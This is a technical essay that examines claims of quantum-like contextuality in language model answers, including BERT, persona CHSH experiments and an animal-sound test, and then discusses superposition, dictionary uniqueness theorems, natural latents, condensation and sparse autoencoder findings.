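Several research groups report contextuality in the answers of language models. Most of their tables also show signalling, which already rules out a joint distribution, so a CHSH value above 2 proves nothing further. Psychologists had the same difficulty with human answers, and researchers have since developed two tests that allow for signalling.

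### Two tests that allow for signalling

The first test corrects the contextual fraction (CF). As Lo and colleagues explain, the non-contextual part of a table has to satisfy no-signalling, so any table with signalling has a contextual fraction above zero. The correction uses the signalling fraction (SF), the share of the data that no compatible family can account for. A table counts as contextual only if

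CF > 2|M| × SF

where |M| is the number of contexts. Specker's triangle has three contexts, so CF has to be more than six times SF. Since CF cannot be greater than 1, a table for the triangle with an SF of 1/6 or more always fails.

The second test comes from Contextuality-by-Default, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala's theory of context-labelled variables. If the outcomes are +1 and −1, and a measurement's average is u in one context and v in the other, its two versions must differ with a probability of at least |u − v|/2. The system is contextual if no joint distribution can reach this minimum for every measurement at once, because the contexts must then change the answers more often than the shifts in the averages require. Without signalling, every minimum is zero and the test becomes the ordinary one.

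There is a simple formula for cyclic systems, in which n measurements with two outcomes each form a ring and neighbours share a context. Such a system is contextual exactly when

s_odd − Δ > n − 2

s_odd is the largest total we can get by adding the n correlations with a minus sign in front of an odd number of them. Δ is the sum of |u − v| over all n measurements. Bell's experiment has n = 4, so the condition is S − Δ > 2, where S is the largest of the CHSH sums.

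One direction of the formula follows from the earlier result that S is at most 2 plus twice the share of trials with a mismatch. If every measurement reaches its minimum, at most Δ/2 of the trials contain a mismatch, so S is at most 2 + Δ.

The boxes with a shared memory have S = 4, but the average of Bob's b′ changes by 2 depending on Alice's choice, so Δ = 2 and S − Δ = 2. They fail the test because signalling can account for all of the excess over 2. Bell's table has S = 2.5 and Δ = 0, so it passes.

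However, Δ includes only influence that changes the averages. The seer's hidden mechanism leaves each average unchanged, so it passes the test even though it is classical.

### Experiments with people

In *Is There Contextuality in Behavioural and Social Systems?* (2016), Dzhafarov, Ru Zhang and Kujala applied the theory to earlier data on opinion polls, visual illusions, word combinations and other tasks. They found no contextuality in any of the data. Their working hypothesis was that human behaviour is context-sensitive but never contextual.

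Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov then published a counterexample in *Snow Queen Is Evil and Beautiful* (2018). Participants chose a character and a characteristic that matched Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Snow Queen". The characters offered were either Gerda and the troll, or the Snow Queen and the old Finn woman. The characteristics offered were either beautiful and unattractive, or kind and evil. In the story, Gerda is beautiful and kind, the troll is unattractive and evil, the Snow Queen is beautiful but evil, and the Finn woman is unattractive but kind.

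Anyone who follows the story therefore produces the correlations of a PR box. If we score the first option in each pair as +1, the two choices are equal in three contexts and opposite in the fourth, so S = 4 and the system is contextual whenever Δ is below 2. Cervantes and Dzhafarov found signalling, but too little to explain the correlations.

The story and the instructions produced the correlations, while the participants determined how often each character was chosen. Each participant also saw both pairs of options together, so one choice could have influenced the other.

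### Pronouns in BERT

Lo and colleagues also built the correlations into their materials. Their example with the apple and the strawberry has three sentences:

| Sentence | Context | The two answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ___ is red and the same one is round | red, round | equal |
| The ___ is round and the same one is sweet | round, sweet | equal |
| The ___ is sweet and the other one is red | sweet, red | different |

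BERT provides one number per sentence, the probability of "apple" rather than "strawberry". No assignment of nouns to the three adjectives fits all the sentences, so the contextual fraction is always 1.

Whether a case passes the tests therefore depends only on signalling. Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probability of "apple" minus the probability of "strawberry" in each sentence. Lo and colleagues prove that SF is the largest of the three in size. To pass the sheaf test, all three must be smaller than 1/6 in size, which means that BERT gives each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in every sentence. For the other test, s_odd is always 3 and

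Δ = |ε₁ − ε₂| + |ε₂ − ε₃| + |ε₃ + ε₁|

so a case passes if Δ is below 2.

The researchers collected adjectives and nouns from Simple English Wikipedia and found 866,108 pairs of nouns that share common adjectives. For each pair, they used the five most frequent shared adjectives. There are 60 ways to choose three of the five in order, which gave 51,966,480 cases:

| Test | Contextual cases | Share of all cases | Share for the most similar 1% of noun pairs |
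|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sheaf criterion | 77,118 | 0.148% | 0.50% |
| Contextuality-by-Default | 36,938,948 | 71.1% | 81.8% |

The two tests disagree so much because BERT usually prefers the same noun in all three sentences, often with near certainty. SF is then close to 1, far above its limit of 1/6. But Δ is close to its limit of 2, so tiny differences in probability decide the result of the Δ test. For "series" and "sheep" with the adjectives "regular", "single" and "famous", SF rounds to 1.000 and Δ is 1.999, so the case is contextual by the Δ test, with a margin of 0.001.

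Suppose BERT prefers "apple" in every sentence of a borderline case but gives "strawberry" small, nonzero probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. By the formula for Δ, the case passes, with Δ below 2, exactly when p₂ is less than p₁ + p₃. If all three probabilities are 1%, for example, Δ is 1.96. If they were independent draws from the same distribution, p₂ would be the largest only a third of the time, so at least two-thirds of the cases would pass. A share of 71% is therefore weak evidence of anything more than small probabilities for the less likely word.

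The sheaf test instead picks out cases in which BERT gives the two answers almost equal probability. If a fair coin replaced BERT, every ε would be zero, so every case would reproduce Specker's triangle exactly and pass both tests.

This also explains the link with similar words. BERT scores each candidate word by comparing its vector with a vector computed for the blank, so nouns with nearby vectors tend to get similar scores. Lo and colleagues derived an equation that links contextuality to the distance between vectors, and found by regression that this distance best predicted contextuality. They suggest that quantum methods may be useful for language tasks, although an ordinary neural network supplied all the probabilities in their study.

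### CHSH values from personas

The persona experiments do not dictate how the answers should be correlated. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, the researchers drew agents at random from a pool of models by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Under each of the four personas, an agent interpreted both ambiguous words in a sentence. There were eight runs:

| Trials | S |
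|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.44 |
| 20 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.33 |
| 200 | 1.83 |

The highest value of S comes from one of the two smallest runs, and the largest run has an S below 2. The paper concludes that the interpretation of language is non-classical, despite its warning about signalling. Its results table gives only S, so a reader cannot calculate Δ from it.

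Agostino and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale in 2026. They used five pairs of ambiguous words and varied the sampling parameters, which control how randomly a model chooses words. Most models had ten trials for each configuration of word pair, word order and parameters. In the first version of the study, with about 26,000 trials on 24 models, S was above 2 in 509 of 1,420 configurations (35.8%). In a later version, with about 32,700 trials on 32 models, S was above 2 in 35.6% of 1,621 configurations.

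For every model with enough data, the most common value of S was close to 2. The spread of the values showed no relationship to the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, hallucination or the detection of nonsense. The highest value was 4, above the quantum maximum of about 2.83. Agostino and colleagues say that the quantum limit does not apply to their test because the test concerns interpretation rather than entangled particles.

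They argue from these results that if interpretation is contextual, the mechanism is "not decomposable in the way that separability requires", so studying a model's behaviour is more appropriate than trying to isolate and inspect its parts. The argument depends on the high values of S being real evidence of contextuality.

### Why the persona tests should not exceed 2

The following analysis is not in either paper. It applies Bell's argument to the protocol and formula that they describe.

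The four instances share no state, so the expected value of S is at most 2 if their random numbers are independent of the personas. Small samples cannot explain an excess, because a complete trial supplies all four outcomes. The four answers about one word give +2 or −2, so averaging over the two words gives −2, 0 or 2 for each trial, and the average over complete trials cannot exceed 2. The excess must therefore come from the formula used to calculate S or from incomplete trials, which would let each correlation be averaged over a different set of trials.

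The formula is enough to explain it. Agostino and colleagues calculate S in three steps:

1. For each trial, compare the answers under A and B, A and B′, A′ and B, and A′ and B′. This gives four products, which are positive for agreement and negative for disagreement.
2. Rescale the list of four products so that its squares add up to 1.
3. Square each entry, average the squares over all trials and multiply by 4. The results take the place of the four correlations E.

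They write the third step with a density matrix, a tool from quantum mechanics, but the arithmetic is the same. Squaring removes the minus signs, so two personas that always agree get the same score as two that always disagree, and the CHSH test depends on the difference between those cases.

The four scores also always add up to 4, which means that

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′) = 4 − 2E(A, B′)

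If the four products are equal in size, every score is 1 and S is 2, which would explain why the values cluster at 2 for every model. S rises above 2 whenever the score for A and B′ is below 1, whether or not the answers are contextual.

Fixed answers can even reach the maximum. Score "financial institution" and "baseball bat" as +1, and "river bank" and "flying animal" as −1. Suppose the instances give these answers in every trial:

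| Persona | "bank" | "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| A, foreign surgeon | +1 | −1 |
| A′, bus driver | +1 | +1 |
| B, haunted by past mistakes | +1 | +1 |
| B′, sales representative | +1 | +1 |

The surgeon agrees with each of Bob's personas about one word and disagrees about the other, so both products are 0. The bus driver agrees with them about both words, so the other two products are 2. After rescaling, the squares are 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the scores are 0, 0, 2 and 2. This gives S = 4, although every answer was fixed in advance. Ordinary correlations would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, giving S = 2.

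Random answers also produce many apparent violations. If a fair coin decided every answer, each trial would contribute 0, 2 or 4 to the average, unless all four products were zero, in which case the list could not be rescaled. With ten usable trials per configuration, S would exceed 2 in about 43% of configurations. If the all-zero trials counted as 0, the share would be about 27%. The reported share of 35.6% lies between these figures, so it is not evidence of contextuality.

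The published numbers fit this account. The 2026 results include 2.22, 2.44 and 3.25, which are 20/9, 22/9 and 26/8, all possible averages of eight or nine trials that each contribute 0, 2 or 4. The 2025 paper describes averaging the products directly, which could not give more than 2 for complete trials. But it reports 2.8 and 2.44, which are 14/5 and 22/9, so a similar formula may have produced them.

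Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)* can calculate S by direct averaging or by the density-matrix method. The full example of the persona test in its documentation keeps only trials with all four outcomes, then uses the density-matrix method. Anyone with the recorded answers could recalculate S by direct averaging without running another trial, and for complete trials the result could not be above 2.

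The experiments do provide evidence of ordinary context-sensitivity. In many conditions, reversing the order of the two ambiguous words changed the probability of a given meaning by more than 0.5.

### Animals and their sounds

Diederik Aerts, Sandro Sozzo and five colleagues used a different design in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test that 81 people had taken in an earlier study. It asks for a good example of "the animal acts", with these options:

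| Measurement | Scored +1 | Scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | horse | bear |
| A′ | tiger | cat |
| B | growls | whinnies |
| B′ | snorts | meows |

In each context, the participant chooses one of four combinations, such as "the horse whinnies" or "the bear growls".

The human answers gave S = 2.42. When the researchers guided ChatGPT and Gemini through the questions in conversation, both models reached 4. The researchers also asked each model to repeat the test 81 times. A prompt that encouraged imagination and originality gave 2.25 for ChatGPT and 2.12 for Gemini, while a more neutral prompt gave 3.09 and 4.

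Ordinary knowledge of animals is enough to produce these values. Horses whinny and bears growl, so the product in the first context is −1. Horses snort, tigers growl and cats meow, so the product is +1 in the other three. The first correlation has a minus sign in S, so S is 4. The participant also sees the animals and the sounds together, so this is not a Bell test with two isolated sides.

The published answers show a large amount of signalling. With the imaginative prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 62% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but only 15% of the time when they were snorting and meowing. Contextuality-by-Default requires S − Δ to be above 2. The published tables give:

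| Participants | S | Δ | S − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 | 3.78 | −1.36 |
| ChatGPT, imaginative prompt | 2.25 | 3.75 | −1.51 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 4.94 | −1.85 |

None of the three is close to being contextual. The last row corrects an apparent misprint, since the published S of 3.09 is possible only if the 22% of answers listed under "cat whinnies" belong under "cat growls". Without the correction, S would be 3.53 and Δ would be 4.49, and ChatGPT's answers would still not be contextual. The paper does not give the separate probabilities for Gemini, so its Δ is unknown.

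Sampling error is also a problem for the lower values. If the 81 answers in each context were independent, ChatGPT's 2.25 would be only about 1.4 standard errors above 2. The answers may not be independent, since the researchers collected them in eight sessions, each with several repetitions.

Sienicki also criticises the paper for describing S = 4 as much stronger entanglement, even though no entangled quantum state can give an S above 2.83. He questions the significance test for the human data too, because it treats S as an average of individual measurements when it is calculated from pooled frequencies. His own description of the results is milder, contextuality in the answers, but by the standard of Contextuality-by-Default even that is too strong for the three tables above.

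Aerts and his co-authors reply to part of this objection in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*. They say no-signalling is essential in physics because it concerns influences across space, while they are studying how words combine into a meaning that the separate words lack. But if "tiger or cat" counts as the same question in both contexts, the shift from tiger to cat alone rules out a single classical probability space, and that shift has an ordinary explanation.

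### What contextual answers would say about internal features

A better experiment might still find contextual answers without any signalling. This would rule out the explanation that a model fixes the sense of each word before it processes the persona, and that the persona only reveals that sense.

A feature dictionary does not depend on that explanation, because it lets the context determine when an atom is active. In the BERT test, a network could have one atom for "apple" and another for "strawberry", each with the same meaning in every sentence. If the network gave the two nouns equal probabilities, its answers would still reproduce Specker's triangle and be as contextual as possible.

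Non-contextual answers would not show that a global dictionary exists either. In the earlier example of sports and court reports, a network could use x₂ to tell the reports apart and answer every question about them correctly. The facts in each report would then determine its answers, so the answers would have a joint distribution, even though x₁ means "injury" in sports reports and "appeal" in court reports. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether features keep their meanings.

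## Does polysemanticity rule out a global dictionary, and when is one guaranteed?

A layer can have a fixed vocabulary of features even if its neurons each respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition, the leading explanation of such neurons, assumes that this vocabulary exists. Each feature always adds the same direction to the activation, and the text determines only how strongly. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition noisily simulates a much larger, sparser network with a separate neuron for every feature. If they are right, the neurons of that larger network are the atoms of a global dictionary.

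### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The first neuron has the value 1 when only feature 1 is active and −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active, so it responds to all three. To read a feature's strength, take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and replace a negative result with zero, as a ReLU does. If the true strengths are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the reading for feature 1 is

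ReLU(s₁ − 0.5s₂ − 0.5s₃)

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. With every active feature at strength 1, the results are:

| Active features | Activation | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout gives the exact strength of a single active feature. When two features are active, it gives half the strength of each, but a better readout could correct this. If strengths cannot be negative and at most two features are active, only the strengths 1, 1 and 0 fit the activation (0.5, 0.866).

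With three active features, the activation no longer determines their strengths, because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometry with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which give readings of 0.3, 0 and 0. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no readout could recover the original three.

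Interference can also change which feature looks strongest. In another of their examples, feature 1 has a direction to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions. If the features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, their readings are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 2 looks weaker than feature 1 although it is twice as strong.

### Interference is not a change of meaning

All these errors occur even though every direction keeps its meaning. The formula for each reading is the same in every text, so anyone who knows the directions and the true strengths can predict the error. In the earlier example of sports and court reports, by contrast, the x₁ direction changes its meaning, and no other feature distorts the reading.

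In real data the two are easy to confuse, because context affects which features occur together. Suppose feature 2 always accompanies feature 1 in code but never does in conversation. A monitor that flags feature 1 when its reading exceeds 0.75 would then always detect it in conversation and never in code. The atom would appear to have changed its meaning under the earlier test, which compares how often an atom is active across contexts when the property is present.

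To tell interference from a change of meaning, a researcher has to compare texts from both contexts, choosing texts in which the same other features are active. If the readings match, interference explains the original difference. If they don't, either the meaning has changed or a feature missing from the researcher's list is interfering. Either problem makes an auditor's alarm unreliable, but interference requires a better readout, while a change of meaning requires different atoms.

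### Polysemanticity without superposition

Neurons can also be polysemantic in layers that store fewer features than they have dimensions. Only some of the possible causes would threaten a global dictionary:

| Cause | Example | Threat to a global dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated features | two features lie along the diagonals of two neurons | No. The atoms lie along the diagonals. |
| Accidents of training | two features share a neuron although others are free | No, if their directions across the whole layer still differ. |
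| Steps in a calculation | a network multiplies x and y by computing ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so one neuron responds when either number is large | No. The atoms are the sum and the difference. |
| A concept the researcher lacks | a direction for entropy responds to heating a gas and also to mixing two gases | No. Only the label is missing. |
| Nonlinear codes | the meaning depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction | Yes, if atoms must be directions. A different kind of fixed code might still work. |
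| Arbitrary binary codes | the layer stores facts under something like serial numbers | Yes. A dictionary could fit, but its atoms would mean nothing to a person. |
| Reuse in different contexts | one direction means "injury" or "appeal" | Yes, unless the dictionary has room for context-specific atoms. |

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not be enough to tell these cases apart, so a count of polysemantic neurons is poor evidence for or against a global dictionary. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that networks can use nonlinear codes but expect such codes to be inefficient, because networks do most of their computation with linear operations.

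### When the data determine the dictionary

A few theorems go further and state conditions under which there is only one dictionary to find. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, start from activations that really are sums of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M atoms. They prove that any other dictionary of M atoms that reproduces the data exactly, with at most K atoms at a time, must contain the same atoms, apart from their order and scale. The proof needs two conditions:

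- No combination of 2K or fewer atoms cancels to zero. This is the earlier requirement for each activation to have a single description, and it is called the spark condition.
- The data contain enough varied samples of every combination of K atoms.

The proof is short when K = 1, because every sample is a multiple of one atom, so the second dictionary must have an atom along the same line. By the spark condition, no two original atoms lie on the same line, so one sample for each of the M original atoms determines the lines of all M atoms in the second dictionary.

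When K = 2, samples that mix atoms 1 and 2 spread over a plane. With enough of these samples, some pair of atoms in the second dictionary must span the same plane. The same is true of the plane for atoms 1 and 3. These two planes meet in the line along atom 1, and the second dictionary must have an atom along that line too. Larger values of K require more such steps.

The 120-degree example meets the spark condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. The activation (0.5, 0.866) can therefore be written either as features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, or as feature 3 at strength −1. Excluding negative strengths would remove this ambiguity, but the theorem allows them.

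If the strengths are random, K + 1 samples of each combination of K atoms are enough. For 10 atoms used two at a time, that means 3 samples of each of 45 combinations, or 135 in total. For 131,072 atoms used 32 at a time, it means about 7 × 10¹²⁹ samples, far more than anyone could collect. This number is sufficient but not known to be necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that computer experiments succeed with less data than their theorems require.

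Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If a second dictionary reproduces the data to within a small error ε, its atoms match the originals to within a constant times ε. They also showed that not every combination has to occur. The result holds if each atom is the only one common to all the combinations that contain it, all atoms appear in equally many combinations, and a weaker form of the spark condition is met.

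For instance, suppose 1,024 atoms are arranged in a square of 32 rows and 32 columns, and every sample uses the atoms of one row or one column. These 64 combinations are enough to identify every atom, because each atom is where one row and one column cross. However, the proof needs an astronomical number of samples for each combination. A researcher who doesn't know the dictionary's true size and allows 1,100 atoms is still guaranteed to recover at least 948 of the 1,024.

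Real concepts can easily break the condition on combinations. If every text that activates "dog" also activates "animal", then no set of combinations has only "dog" in common. A dictionary could merge the two into one atom for "dog, which is an animal" and describe the same texts with fewer active atoms. "Sidewalktree" is a merger of the same kind. The spark condition may also fail in a real network, and checking it for a large dictionary is impractical because the problem is NP-hard. The constant that multiplies ε could also be large, which would make the guarantee weak for a dictionary with a noticeable reconstruction error.

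Both theorems assume that the data came from a dictionary, so neither proves that one exists, but they do suggest a way to test for existence. If a global dictionary meets the spark condition, and conversation and code each contain enough varied combinations of all its atoms, then any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that fits either one must be the global dictionary. Two local dictionaries that both fit but do not match would therefore show that one of these assumptions is false. The false assumption may be the one about variety rather than existence, because a collection of code probably never activates the atoms for tennis or poetry.

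### Whether a sparse autoencoder can find the dictionary

A unique dictionary may still be hard to find, and Hillar and Sommer left open when training is guaranteed to converge on it. Two groups studied this question for sparse autoencoders in 2025, with different simplifications.

Cui and colleagues analysed an autoencoder that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. They argue that the true directions minimise its reconstruction error when the stored features form regular shapes such as the 120-degree arrangement. But the readings along those directions are wrong whenever interfering features are active together. Recovery is exact only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. They state that no other dictionary of the same size does as well in that limit.

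A counterexample that is not in the paper shows that this uniqueness claim needs a limit on the number of active atoms. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores four features, in the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). We can rotate all four atoms together, as with the disc of the Bloch Walk. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the autoencoder still reproduces every activation perfectly, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z along each axis. For the activation (1, 0), the true dictionary uses one atom of strength 1, while the rotated one uses two atoms of strength 0.71 each. Setting K = 1 would exclude the rotated dictionary, and the usual penalty on total strength would count against it.

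The wrong atoms can even reconstruct activations better than the true ones. In the 120-degree example, an autoencoder with room for four atoms could use the same four directions to reproduce every activation, including those with two active features. The true directions reproduce those two-feature activations at only half their length.

The second group allowed for one more kind of ambiguity. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, do not assume that anyone knows the number of features. They count two dictionaries as equivalent if one merely splits a feature of the other into several atoms that combine to give it. For example, separate atoms for "injury in a football report" and "injury in a tennis report" could both be parts of a single "injury" feature. Under this definition, they prove that the features are identifiable if

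- strengths are never negative, and each input has only a few active features
- each feature is reasonably strong, on average, where it occurs
- the features' directions are nearly perpendicular
- no feature accompanies another too often.

The last condition is the most demanding. If there are n features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 features. Every input that contains "dog" would also contain "animal", and many ordinary pairs, such as "tennis" and "Wimbledon", would probably exceed the limit too.

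Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds every feature. The method gives all the autoencoder's neurons the same fixed negative offset, so that each is active on only a small share of inputs. The proof assumes that the features have random directions and are about equally common. It also requires at least roughly n^1.5 neurons for n features, or a million for 10,000 features, though simulations needed far fewer. In a test with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap between features approached 1/√256, or 6.25%.

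Language models probably break both assumptions. Related concepts, such as "king" and "queen", often have related directions, and some concepts are thousands of times more common than others. These proofs therefore do not apply to language models as they stand. Autoencoders may still work on language models, but that has to be tested by experiment.

### Natural latents

Two networks, or a network and a person, might share a concept without storing it as the same direction or as a direction at all. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have looked for conditions that guarantee such a shared concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations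 without observing it directly. The theorem involves two conditions on a latent variable:

- *Mediation*: once we know the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. It accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it accurately from either of two well-separated regions, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other.

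The main theorem is that any mediating variable L determines any redundant variable R. The reason is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given L. R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so for a fixed value of L it equals two independent quantities that always agree. This is possible only if both are constant, so R has just one possible value for each value of L.

If one agent uses a natural latent, that variable is therefore a function of whatever mediating variable the other agent uses. If both use natural latents, each can translate the other's variable into its own. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. The other agent could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, since each is trivially a mediator. The first agent's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

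The theorem still works if its conditions hold only approximately. In one numerical example, someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The mediator is the coin's bias, which is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The more common side in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

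Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two fair coins agree 90% of the time. Any quantity we can work out with certainty from either coin alone must be a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins tend to agree. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of observation X₁ always equals some function of observation X₂, and the two observations are independent given that shared value.

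X₁ and X₂ could be two halves of a text, and the latent variables could be a network's features. The topic of the text might be close to a natural latent. But a name that appears once, in the first half, fails the redundancy condition because nobody can recover it from the second half. Mediation can also fail if the features leave out part of what connects the two halves.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees less than a dictionary requires. In the theorem, "a function of" allows functions of any complexity, so two agents can share a natural latent even if one stores it in a single direction and the other spreads it across the layer.

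Mediation is the same condition that Fine's theorem places on a hidden variable. The theorem about the two agents also assumes that they agree on a joint distribution of the observations from the start. If the observations came from a contextual table, no such distribution would cover all the contexts, so this theorem could not be applied to them as a whole.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a dictionary contains many concepts, most of which concern only part of a text. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends natural latents to whole systems of concepts. In Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), a clerk answers visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to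 organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

In *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026), a small example shows how this rewards shared concepts. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One way to store the data is to write down each word separately, at 2 bits per word. Another is to store the topic once, tagged with all three words, and add 1 bit per word to say which of the two it is. A third way tags the topic with words 2 and 3 only, so the full 2 bits are needed for word 1:

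| Question | Information in the answer | Words stored separately | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the representation that tags the topic correctly never uses more information than the answer contains. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In such a representation, any single variable in a concept's scope (the set of variables the concept is about) determines the concept. Here, any one of the three words reveals the topic.

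Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables agree once their concepts are bundled by scope. For each scope, the bundle contains the concept stored there and all the concepts of wider scope, and each condensation's bundle is a function of the other's. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain that a similar result holds for nearly perfect condensations, but the bundle may need to be slightly larger because information can leak into neighbouring concepts. They also derive the agreement between natural latents as a special case, in which one concept is shared by all the variables and no others are shared.

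Demski notes that some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. An example is the earlier case of two independent fair coins, A and B, with C yes exactly when they agree. Any two of these variables are independent, so there is nothing to store in a shared notebook. Storing the three separately takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2. A layer that computes whether two properties match could produce features with exactly this pattern. Demski also points out that the theory ignores the amount of computation required, so a concept might be easy to retrieve but very hard to use.

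A sparse autoencoder does not give its features scopes, so Kirchner assigned them by measuring which words each feature correlated with. He used the resulting scores to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, but did not test the theorem's central prediction, that two good representations agree on their concepts.

Scopes could also describe features that are only partly global. If the variables came from different subject areas instead of different word positions, one concept might have a scope that includes both conversation and code, while another might have a scope of code alone. But the theorem requires a joint distribution over the variables from both areas, which separate collections of conversation and code do not provide. Matched pairs of texts would provide one, such as the same instructions written in English and as a program, though the result could then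 depend on how researchers chose the pairs.

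## What have attempts to find one dictionary shown?

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on many language models. A dictionary's reconstruction error is evidence about whether a global dictionary exists, and comparisons between dictionaries are evidence about whether it is unique. Its adequacy depends on whether its atoms explain what the model does.

### How much a dictionary leaves out

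Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. On average, 35 to 44 atoms were active at a time. Five of the eight show the trend:

| Atoms in the dictionary | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 |

The first doubling of the dictionary's size reduced the error by 18%, and the last reduced it by only 6%. A larger dictionary fits better, but these figures are no evidence that the error would reach zero at any practical size.

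Small errors in reconstructing a layer's activations can make a model much worse at predicting text. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when one layer's activations were replaced with reconstructions from even the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers at once could make this worse. The estimate relies on extrapolated curves for how performance improves with computing power, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right curve is hard to find.

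Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied this remainder, the autoencoder's error, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of it. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that a bigger dictionary might still learn. A slower, more careful method of choosing the strengths reduced this half only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. This is some of the better evidence against the existence of one dictionary in a strict sense, because part of the activation may not be a sparse sum of directions.

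Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that the remainder a dictionary leaves unexplained reflects how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". He trained a dictionary of 50,000 atoms on a layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, which left 13.6% of the variance unexplained. He then trained a second model to predict the remainder from the atoms' strengths and products of those strengths. In a test with 250 active atoms, this removed 23% of the error.

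However, 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part of the second model, a weighted sum of the same strengths. Adding such a sum has the same effect as changing the atoms' directions, so an ordinary dictionary could have made most of this correction. The other 4.5% came from products of strengths, which an ordinary dictionary can't express.

One list of atoms can reproduce most of the variance in a layer's activations across varied text, but none of the dictionaries described here reproduces the activations exactly. Whether a global dictionary exists therefore depends on how much error we accept.

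### Different random seeds

A seed determines the random numbers from which an autoencoder's training starts. If only one dictionary fits and training reliably finds it, different seeds should produce the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the atoms of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. A pair counted as a match if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. This lenient threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but chance matches are rare because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

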